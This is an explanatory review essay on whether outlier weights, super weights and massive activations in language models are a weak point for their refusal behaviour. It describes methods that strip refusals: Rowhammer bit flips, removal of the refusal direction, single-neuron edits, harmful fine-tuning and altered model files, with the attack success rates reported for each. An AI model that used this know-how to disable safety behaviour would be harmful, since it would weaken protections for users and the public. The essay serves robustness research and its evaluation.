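# Outlier weights and activations as a weak point for the safety behaviour of language models

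## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, and developers then train most models further so that they decline requests for help with serious harm. Nearly all of the weights matter little individually, but a few matter a great deal. In the best-known case, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing a single weight out of about seven billion from the open model Llama-7B left it unable to write coherent text.

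If a model depends this heavily on so few numbers, a faulty memory chip, an attacker who flips a few bits or someone who makes a very small edit to the model file might change those numbers and switch off the model's refusals. This worry combines several claims of quite different strength, and separating them takes some background.

### Inside a language model

A model's weights are numbers that are set during training and then kept in memory. Its activations are numbers it computes from those weights while processing a particular input. A corrupted activation affects at most the work in progress, but a corrupted weight affects every answer until someone reloads the model.

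Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, describe what each layer does to it. An attention block works out how much each token should draw on the others and moves information between them accordingly. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then treats each token separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. MLP blocks do much of the work of recalling facts. Both kinds of block add their results to the stream:

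stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, then, the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks so far have added. A very large number that enters early stays in the sum and reaches every later block unless some block cancels it. Models also rescale the vector before most blocks, dividing every coordinate by the same factor, which grows with the vector's overall size. One enormous coordinate inflates that factor, which shrinks all the other coordinates the block receives.

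*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a very few activations as much as 100,000 times larger than the rest, whose values stay nearly the same whatever the input. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as pervasive.

### How a model learns to refuse

Language models learn to refuse requests largely in post-training, which adjusts weights the model already uses for everything else. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models hardly ever refuse before this stage. Afterwards they reliably refuse harmful requests, and they also refuse more harmless ones.

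Developers usually start with worked examples. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam gave a model their written safety policy along with a request and had it produce several candidate answers with reasoning. A second model removed answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A third rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy, and Beam then trained on the results without seeing the policy. The developers repeated this process, each time adding the prompts on which the previous version had failed. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the final dataset for that stage.

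Many developers also train models on preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes pairs of answers to the same harmful prompt, with the safe one marked as chosen and the unsafe one as rejected. These pairs train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and the scores guide further training of the assistant.

Refusal is only one part of safety behaviour, and for some models it is a shrinking part. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company's earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the prompt. From GPT-5 on, OpenAI has instead rewarded the most helpful answer that stays within its safety policy and penalised violations according to their severity. A model trained this way may answer a risky question in general terms and withhold the dangerous details. A test that only counts refusals would not detect it if the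 model stopped withholding them.

### Two measurements, and the trouble with gibberish

Studies of damaged models rely on two numbers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The experimenter runs a passage of N tokens through the model, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities )

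A perplexity of 6 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Treating every token as equally likely gives a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary, which for most models is in the tens of thousands. In Yu and colleagues' experiment on Llama-7B, perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Some researchers instead use a second model to measure the perplexity of the first model's answers, to check whether they read like language at all.

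Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as scored by a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or, most often, another language model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that many studies count a request as a success if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds 1% of the time, 90 attempts give a rate of about 60%, so rates from studies that allow different numbers of attempts are not comparable.

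The choice of judge can matter even more. The simplest kind searches for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as a success, even if the answer is nonsense. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0% under phrase matching, but 2.7% when a language model rated how specific and convincing each answer was. They read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

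Judges that are language models fail less predictably. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks, including multiple-choice science questions. Some of these models then answered even harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of those meaningless answers as unsafe, and its harmfulness scores rose with the perplexity of the output. The likely reason is that the classifier had learned from fluent text and had no sound basis for judging anything else. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels and found a wider problem, with accuracy often falling close to chance on the distorted outputs that attacks produce.

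*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) keeps its judge from counting nonsense as harmful by instructing it to class incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. But a completely wrecked model would then get a perfect safety score. *SafeStart* (2026) uses two judges and a separate screen for degenerate text, which flags an answer when more than half of its three-word sequences repeat. Some check of this kind is close to essential for damaged models. A higher attack success rate is good evidence of lost refusal only if the judge does not count gibberish as a successful attack and the model's perplexity or task performance has stayed about the same.

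### The premises

The claim that outliers are a weak point for safety needs three things to be true together:

1. A few large values are indispensable to the model.
2. Faults or small edits can reach those values and exploit them.
3. Refusal depends on them more than general ability does.

The claim that some outlier weights are indispensable has the most direct support. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set previously identified super weights (single weights whose removal wrecks a model) to zero in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in every one. In five other models, they removed weights chosen only for their large magnitude and found no measurable effect, so a weight's size alone does not show that it is indispensable.

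Whether a fault can reach and exploit an outlier depends on who or what causes the fault. Because of how computers store numbers, a single flipped bit can also turn an ordinary weight into an enormous one. The model may then fail because of an outlier that the fault itself created. Such a failure would show that large values are dangerous, but not that the outliers already in a healthy model are its weak point.

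The claim depends mostly on the premise about refusal, which is in tension with the premise that the value is indispensable. If everything the model does depends on the value, destroying it should remove fluent speech along with refusal, leaving a model that doesn't refuse requests but can't usefully answer them either. For the claim to hold, some change to the value must remove refusal while preserving general ability. Evidence that a model breaks when it loses an outlier cannot establish this.

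There is some reason to think refusal can be fragile. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse by three different methods and found that the method changes how the model computes refusal internally. No method met all three of their goals, which were to spread refusal beyond a few fragile components, preserve general ability, and keep the behaviour correctable with small edits. But a component can be fragile without containing any of the model's largest values. Finding an overlap between outliers and the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers, would not settle whether refusal depends on outliers either. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which can steer refusal need not be the only way the model represents it.

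### Collapse, degradation and lost refusal

Damage to a model can have at least three outcomes, which discussions of outliers often conflate. The model may collapse and produce nonsense. It may degrade, still writing fluently but making more mistakes. Or it may stay fluent and capable but stop refusing harmful requests. Only the third outcome subverts safety behaviour. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reports that outcome after deliberate bit flips, with attack success rates of 80–98% and little loss of usefulness. This shows that the outcome is possible, but not that outliers are responsible for it.

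Telling the outcomes apart takes more than one measurement. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights of OLMo-7B, another open model, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, which is clearly collapse. Accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the accuracy score alone would have suggested degradation. A model can still pick the most likely of four given answers after it has lost the ability to write one.

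Collapse and degradation can still do harm. A collapsed model causes an outage, which is serious if a hospital or an emergency line depends on it. Degradation may be worse where a language model monitors other systems for dangerous behaviour, because there is no outward sign that it is missing more cases. But these are reliability failures, and the ordinary remedies for unreliable software apply to them. A fluent model that has stopped refusing is harder to notice, because its harmless conversations look the same as before.

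### Who or what changes the numbers

Cosmic rays, worn memory cells and defective processors can change a number in a model without anyone choosing which one. If errors are equally likely to hit any weight, a single error in a model with seven billion weights has a one-in-seven-billion chance of hitting a particular one. The risk from accidents therefore depends as much on how many values are indispensable as on how badly the model fails without them. Numerical failures can also happen on hardware that works correctly, when a model's outliers are too large for the number format. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Google's Gemma 3 grew past 65,536, roughly the limit of a common 16-bit format, and turned into infinities.

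An attacker who alters memory can choose a target but can make only a few changes. The usual technique is Rowhammer, in which heavy access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in nearby rows. This requires considerable access to the system. Coalson and colleagues assume an attacker who runs programs on the same graphics processor as the victim and generally knows the model's weights. They also assume that the machine's error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect or repair small errors, is switched off. Because the attacker can flip so few bits, a small set of decisive values would be very useful to them.

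Someone who edits a model file before release, or who downloads an open model and passes on a changed copy, faces no such limit and can alter any weight and test the result at leisure. *Mask2Shield* (2026) studies a defence against one version of this threat, in which the editor removes the neurons (single units inside the model) that matter most for safety. Fine-tuning, or further training, is simpler still. According to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), even a limited amount of fine-tuning on harmful examples can substantially weaken refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that several studies have found that training on harmless data can do the same. An editor with the whole file therefore has little need to target outliers, unless doing so allows a change too small for anyone inspecting the file to notice.

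## Kinds of outlier, and what happens when one is removed

Research on outliers in language models covers at least four kinds: coordinates that are large for most tokens, single activations that are enormous at one or two tokens, coordinates that become large only in the last layer, and individual weights. They arise in different parts of a model, and removing them does very different amounts of damage, so whether a few large values are indispensable depends on the kind.

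### Four kinds of outlier

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, came across outlier dimensions while trying to store large models in 8-bit numbers. Existing methods began to fail once models reached about 6.7 billion weights, because a handful of coordinates had unusually large values. They called a coordinate an outlier feature if its magnitude is at least 6 in at least 25% of the model's layers and for at least 6% of tokens.

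These thresholds are practical choices. With a threshold of six, handling the larger values separately stopped the loss of quality, and the other two thresholds pick out exactly one outlier in the smallest model studied. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six coordinates. Setting such coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random coordinates.

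A massive activation is a single number at one coordinate and one token. Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, each layer outputs about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. The largest is around 2,600 and the median is 0.2. Massive activations nearly always appear at the first token. In some models they also appear at punctuation marks or at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

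Sun and colleagues used the thresholds from *LLM.int8()* to identify outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They found 10 in the smaller model and 25 in the larger, and none contained a massive activation. This follows partly from the definitions, since a value that is huge at two tokens out of several thousand cannot meet the 6% requirement on its own. Still, the result means that evidence about one kind of outlier does not automatically apply to the other.

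The last layer has outlier dimensions of its own. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for last-layer dimensions whose typical value, over 50,000 passages of text, was among the most extreme 1% in that layer. Eight models each had between 4 and 38 such dimensions, most of which were not outliers in earlier layers. In most of the models, these dimensions raise the probability of common words. When the researchers switched off all the other last-layer dimensions in Pythia-12B, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Guessing a common word is a sensible default, and the other dimensions normally outweigh it when the context calls for a rarer word.

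Removing these last-layer dimensions does moderate damage but doesn't make the models collapse. In six of the eight models, the share of next words predicted correctly fell by 5 to 19 percentage points. In Qwen-14B, for example, it fell from 49.9% to 32.2%. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B it fell by less than half a point. All eight models still predicted the right word at least 30% of the time.

Weights can be outliers too. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, class a weight as an outlier if its magnitude is more than 1,000 times the average in its row of the matrix. Super weights are defined by the effect of removing them, not by their size. They are large, but Yu and colleagues found that Llama-7B has other weights that are larger than its super weight and matter far less.

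### How one weight produces a massive activation

Massive activations begin in an MLP block. In most current models this block has an extra step: it multiplies the token's vector by two matrices side by side, applies the nonlinear function to one of the results, and multiplies the two results together entry by entry. If an entry is large in both, the product is very large. A final matrix then converts these intermediate values x into the block's output. Each coordinate of the output is a sum over all of them, each times its own weight w:

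output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each output is a sum of intermediate values multiplied by weights, and usually no single product matters much. But when an outlier value is multiplied by an outlier weight, their product is much larger than the rest of the sum. Yu and colleagues identify that weight as the super weight and the result as the massive activation. When they set the super weight of Llama-7B to zero, the massive activation shrank by 75%, so the weight causes most of it.

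This leaves open why so few tokens are affected. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (a different team from the Sun and colleagues of 2024), found that the responsible block in Llama 2 7B behaves approximately like this:

output ≈ λ × (how far the token's vector points in a certain direction)²

The factor λ is very large for a few output coordinates and ordinary for the rest. The output grows with the square of the token's component along that direction, so a token with a tenth of the component gets a hundredth of the output. All the affected coordinates respond to nearly the same direction, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

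The first token's representation points in that direction almost regardless of which token it is. The token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention block always applies the same transformation to it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, over 98% of the tokens produced a massive activation there, though the same tokens rarely did so later in a text.

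Skip connections, the additions by which each block's output joins the residual stream, then carry the massive activation through the model. The middle blocks hardly alter it, because the values they add at the affected coordinates are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel it by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign. When Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) removed the skip connections in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, the massive activations disappeared from the middle layers, which shows that those layers had only been passing them on. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces the growth to one layer, where the first token's magnitude rises abruptly.

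### What massive activations do

The rescaling before most blocks removes nearly everything that distinguishes a token with a massive activation from other such tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these tokens became almost identical after the block that creates the spike, whatever they had been before. This gives the model a fixed reference point in every text. Many of its attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention block, direct much of their attention to that point. Researchers call a token that attracts attention regardless of its content an attention sink.

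A head's attention weights must add up to one, so even when no token is relevant, the attention has to go somewhere. It can go to a sink token, which carries almost no information. An and colleagues found that sink tokens contribute relatively little to a head's output despite the attention they receive. If a head places 90% of its attention on a sink token, the contribution of all the other tokens shrinks to a tenth. On this account, the sink controls the size of the head's output. The share of attention that went to outlier tokens varied between 20% and 95%, which suggests that models adjust it to the context.

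Sun and colleagues explain massive activations more simply, as constants that the model has learned to rely on. When they replaced each one with its average value over many texts, the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B stayed at 5.47. When they set the same few activations to zero, perplexity became too large to compute and average accuracy on five tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. So the model still works when these values are fixed, as long as they are not removed. The two accounts are compatible, because the activation can be constant while the attention it receives changes.

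Massive activations may also help during training. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so gradients (the signals used to adjust the weights) build up there. Rescaling a large vector weakens the gradient that passes back through it, which would limit the build-up. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) tested this in a small model with 51 million weights. The weakening depended on the overall size of the token's vector, and removing the most massive coordinate changed that size by only about 5%, so no single value was essential for this purpose in that model. The benefit also would not matter to a finished model that is only answering questions.

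*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) examines whether massive activations cause attention sinks or the reverse by comparing the layers at which they appear. Massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in a Pythia model and at the same layer in a Llama model. The paper concludes that the mechanism differs between architectures. Damage to a massive activation can therefore spread through attention in some models, but the route may vary.

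### Whether a model needs them at all

Recent training experiments suggest that capable language models don't need massive activations, so this weak point may not be permanent. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. The standard design had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Adding a rescaling step at the output of each block reduced the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8. A variant that also changed how the attention block rescales its inputs reduced it to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. In both cases the attention sinks remained about as strong as in the standard design.

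The size of the spike also depends on ordinary training settings, such as weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned weight decay off, the largest activation grew past 12,000 and perplexity got slightly worse. McClendon and colleagues found that stronger weight decay makes massive activations peak earlier and at a lower value. They also cite Park and colleagues, who used a different optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) to train a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens. That model did not develop the usual outliers.

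*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from a different kind of experiment. If massive activations exist only because the residual stream has to serve as both scratchpad and final answer, a model with a separate channel for the answer should not develop them. Vemula trained two such models, with 160 million and 290 million weights. Both developed an outlier in the new channel, concentrated on the first token. A penalty meant to discourage writing to the channel made the outlier more persistent.

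This is good evidence that models benefit from some constant signal at the start of a text, but weaker evidence that the signal must be massive. At the larger size, the biggest coordinate in the new channel was on average 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in the standard model, and both models predicted text about equally well. In the standard model, the outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it was arguably closer to an outlier dimension than to a massive activation as Sun and colleagues define it. Changing how the attention block rescales its inputs reduced the ratio to 6.8, again with little harm to text prediction.

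A remedy that works in one model does not always work in another. Sun and colleagues prevented massive activations in a small GPT-2 model by giving its attention blocks explicit constants to use instead. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that this method is ineffective in some other cases. The same paper found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, an ordinary open model, so a model can lack them even when nobody has tried to remove them.

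Even the position of a massive activation depends partly on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M that differed in their random starting point, and the three largest coordinates were different in every version. Within a single training run, however, the positions settled early and did not change. Yu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B had their super weights in the same places as the original models. The super weights therefore existed before these models learned to refuse anything, and training them to refuse did not move the super weights, though refusal could still have come to depend on them later.

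### Removing one weight from Llama-7B

Yu and colleagues compared the intact Llama-7B with three altered versions:

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

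The comparison with the 7,000 other weights is strong evidence that size alone does not explain a weight's importance. If it did, removing thousands of large weights should have done at least as much harm as removing one.

The average accuracy of 35.1% understates the damage, because most of the seven tests are multiple choice. On a test that requires the model to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Without its super weight, the model tends to predict words and punctuation that carry little meaning. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top choice was "the", at 9.0%. Removing the last-layer outlier dimensions usually makes common words less likely, which is another reason to distinguish them from super weights.

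Restoring the massive activation while leaving the super weight at zero tests whether the weight matters only because it creates that activation. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the activation explains only part of the damage. A likely reason is that the super weight also affects the same coordinate at every other token, where its contribution is not massive but the model still uses it. The 42% figure may be too high, because two of the restored model's seven scores match the intact model's to the second decimal place, which would be surprising in a model whose perplexity is still 721.

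Yu and colleagues also tried increasing super weights instead of removing them, and moderate increases slightly improved accuracy in the models they tested. A fault in a super weight could therefore destroy the model or make almost no difference, depending on how it changes the value.

### When removing the largest weights does nothing

Yu and colleagues studied a fairly narrow set of models, mainly from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi families. In July 2026 Subramanian and colleagues extended the test to ten models. The five with published super-weight positions collapsed. Perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 9.48 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and became too large to compute in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on four-choice science questions fell to within about two percentage points of chance in OLMo-1B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

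The researchers also checked whether super weights depend on the input by running 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and recording which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weights did so for every passage, and the next most frequent did so for only 63%, so the important positions are a stable property of the trained model.

The five unharmed models were the ones for which the researchers had no published positions and removed the two largest weights instead. These weights were not especially small. The largest in Qwen2.5-1.5B had a magnitude of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

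Either these five models have no super weights, or searching by size failed to find them. Subramanian and colleagues say that the phenomenon does not apply to all models, but acknowledge that a search based on activations might have found weights that theirs missed. Llama-7B, for example, does have a super weight, but several of its other weights are larger, so removing its two largest would probably have done nothing either.

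Experiments on massive activations help decide between the two readings. If removing a model's massive activations destroys it, the model depends on a few extreme values, regardless of the effect of removing its largest weights. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* and Raman and colleagues tested this on four of the same models or close relatives of them. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text before and after each change. The starting values differ because the groups measured perplexity differently.

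| Model | Two largest weights set to zero | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.96 → 11.96 | 9.07 → 6,249 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.51 → 9.51 | 7.26 → 18,441 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.92 → 8.92 | 6.94 → 21,601 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.08 → 24.04 | 6.38 → 7.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.21 → 12.21 | not tested |

Size was almost certainly a poor guide for the three Llama models, because they collapse without their massive activations and so do contain something indispensable. *Float8@2bits* (2026), a paper on compressing models, supports this for Llama-3.1-8B. It applies the detection method of Yu and colleagues, which looks for spikes in activations, and treats the model as having super weights. But nobody has shown that removing a single weight would make any of the three models collapse. Several weights could jointly produce a massive activation, in which case removing one of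 them might do little harm.

Removing Gemma-2-9B's massive activations raised perplexity by only about 11%, so the model may really have no super weight, or at least none that works in the way Yu and colleagues describe. It is unclear whether Qwen2.5-1.5B has a super weight. Raman and colleagues found that removing the massive activations in the larger Qwen2.5-7B ruined that model, but the smaller one may not behave the same way.

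Massive activations can also be unimportant to a model, and Gemma-2-9B is not the only example. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that removing them barely affects Phi-4 (6.08 to 6.23) or Gemma-3-12B (5.49 to 5.52), while Gemma-3-4B goes from 6.88 to 172. It finds no reliable sign that distinguishes the vulnerable models from the others. Models whose massive activations rise suddenly, stay level and then fall suddenly tend to suffer more, but there are exceptions.

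Raman and colleagues report a result that is hard to reconcile with the others. Removing the spike at the output of the MLP block made the model collapse, but removing it just before the block's final matrix did almost no harm, raising perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B only from 6.94 to 7.15. Yet they say that removal at the earlier point also stops the massive activation from forming. If so, the model should have collapsed there too, as Llama-7B did when Yu and colleagues removed a weight from the same matrix. One possible explanation is that the size threshold missed some of the spikes at the earlier point, so the intervention removed less than intended.

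### Critical groups of weights

A model can also depend on a small group of weights even if it could work without any single one of them. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) ranks weights by a score that combines a weight's value with how sensitive the model's errors are to it. In Llama-3.2-3B, setting about 1,500 high-ranking weights to zero, roughly one in two million, brought scores on most of the paper's coding, mathematics and commonsense tests close to zero. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by value alone or by sensitivity alone did much less damage.

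Llama-3.2-3B is also one of the models that Subramanian and colleagues could not harm by removing its largest weights. Together, the two results are further evidence that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. The critical weights that Datta and colleagues found were mostly in the last layers, whereas the super weights that Yu and colleagues found are usually in early ones, so the two kinds may well be different weak points.

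The damage in their examples took more than one form. With about 8,000 weights removed, Qwen3-4B answered one arithmetic problem by repeating the name "Greg". In another version of the experiment, the model answered the same problem fluently but wrongly divided $20 among three siblings instead of four. Damage to a few weights can therefore leave a model that still writes well but reasons badly, at least on some questions.

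In mixture-of-experts models, whole MLP blocks can be critical. Each layer has many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes its output repetitive and uninformative. These experts produce the model's massive activations, and its attention sinks collapse without them. Removing them is particularly damaging to mathematical reasoning. As with super weights, post-training does not change which experts are critical.

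The three experts are a small fraction of the model's 6,144, but each contains several million weights. The experiment removes all of these weights at once, so it does not show what would happen if only a few changed. It does show that this function depends on a few experts, even though the model's knowledge is spread over thousands.

Critical weights can also be poor places to teach a model something new. Subramanian and colleagues trained only super-weight positions in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, between 100 and 8,192 at a time, and accuracy on the science questions dropped to chance. In OLMo-1B, training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%. This suggests that training almost any other weights would be a better way to change a model's behaviour in a controlled way.

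### How far the first premise holds

In many models, but not all, a few large values are indispensable, though not because they are large. Llama-7B can lose 7,000 of its largest weights with little effect, and Phi-4 can lose its massive activations. The size of a weight or an activation is therefore not enough to show that it is a weak point. Someone has to remove or change the value in that particular model and measure what happens.

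The experiments also tested only general abilities, namely predicting text, answering questions, solving problems and writing code. None tested whether the damaged models still refuse harmful requests. In some experiments, removing a single weight made the model collapse. The cases more relevant to the safety claim are those in which a damaged model stays fluent, as with the last-layer outlier dimensions and some of the weights that Datta and colleagues removed. Those models lost some accuracy, but whether they would have lost their refusals first depends on where and how a model represents refusal.

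## Whether refusal depends on outlier dimensions

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model declines a harmful request. Most research on how models represent refusal builds on this finding. If that direction lay mainly along outlier dimensions, damage to a few outliers might remove refusal. Checking which coordinates make up the direction would partly answer whether refusal depends on outliers. This should be fairly easy, but researchers have mostly studied outliers and refusal separately, so most of the relevant evidence is indirect.

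### The refusal direction

A direction is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. Researchers usually calculate the refusal direction by averaging the stream over many harmful requests and subtracting its average over many harmless ones:

refusal direction = average stream for harmful requests − average stream for harmless requests

Each number in the result is the average shift in one coordinate when a request is harmful. Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction causes refusal or only accompanies it. Chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed the stream's component along the direction. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

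Later studies also found that directions like this one control refusal, but several found more than one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found families of directions that can each control it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering a model along them (pushing its activations that way) produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

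Refusals on safety grounds seem to be simpler than other refusals. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction is enough to control them, though several distinct directions work about equally well. For refusals in other contexts, even five directions together did not give reliable control. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) likewise finds that refusals of harmful requests vary along fewer dimensions than mistaken refusals of harmless ones. These findings make it more plausible that a small amount of damage could remove the refusals that matter for safety.

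### How few components refusal needs

*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports the most extreme result. In each of seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models with between 1.7 and 70 billion weights, changing the activity of one MLP neuron (an intermediate value inside an MLP block) was enough to suppress most refusals. The attack success rate on 100 harmful requests averaged 91.7%, with only coherent answers counted as successes. One version of the change lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and by 18.2 points in Llama-3.1-70B. A milder version had nearly the same effect on refusals and lowered scores by only 0.6 points on average.

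These neurons predate safety training. Kazemi and colleagues examined the four Qwen3 models for which they could also get the base version, which is the model before alignment training. In each base version, the same neuron already responded differently to most harmful and harmless requests. Training seems to have connected this existing signal to refusal.

Removing a whole refusal direction from the same seven models worked about as well, with an average attack success rate of 93.1%. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), however, reports that removing one direction from Qwen3 models suppressed refusal only in those with fewer than 8 billion weights. Kazemi and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' step-by-step reasoning, which may account for the difference.

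Other studies of neurons found less extreme concentration. Kazemi and colleagues cite earlier estimates that about 5% or 3% of neurons are critical for safety, or under 0.6% within selected layers. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) switched off 0.1% of the MLP activations in eight Llama and Qwen models. Refusal rates on 100 harmful requests fell from 78–93% to 2–58%, and the answers remained coherent. But a model that has stopped refusing does not necessarily give a harmful answer, and a judge's harmfulness scores rose much less, by an average of 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models.

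Changing a small share of the weights can also have a large effect. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, changed 0.19% of the weights in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The attack success rate reached 53%, while accuracy on general tests fell only from 52.2% to 51.6%. Changing 2.95% of the weights raised the attack success rate to 91% but reduced accuracy to 47.1%. They counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so the rates may be too high. Since 0.19% of this model is about 13 million weights, the result falls far short of showing that refusal depends on only a few weights.

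Damage to a few attention heads could make a model refuse more or less often, depending on which heads are damaged. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues that current training methods concentrate safety in a small number of heads. In Llama-2, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) reduced the influence of the eight most important ones. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models. Removing 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%.

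Studies disagree about which layers produce refusal. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places it mainly in MLP layers and in the middle of the network. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that attention blocks detect harm and MLP blocks, mostly in late layers, then write the refusal into the residual stream. Post-training mainly strengthens this second step. Zhao and colleagues, cited in *Minionese* (2026), extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

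Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* that attention blocks contribute more to the refusal direction than MLP blocks do. They analysed the model only up to the layer where removing the direction works best, so their results may reflect how the model recognises harm more than how it writes the refusal. In the four models they studied, intervening on 28–48% of the blocks before that layer reproduced 88–101% of the full effect. By this measure, refusal is much less concentrated than the single-neuron result suggests, though one neuron may still be enough to switch it off.

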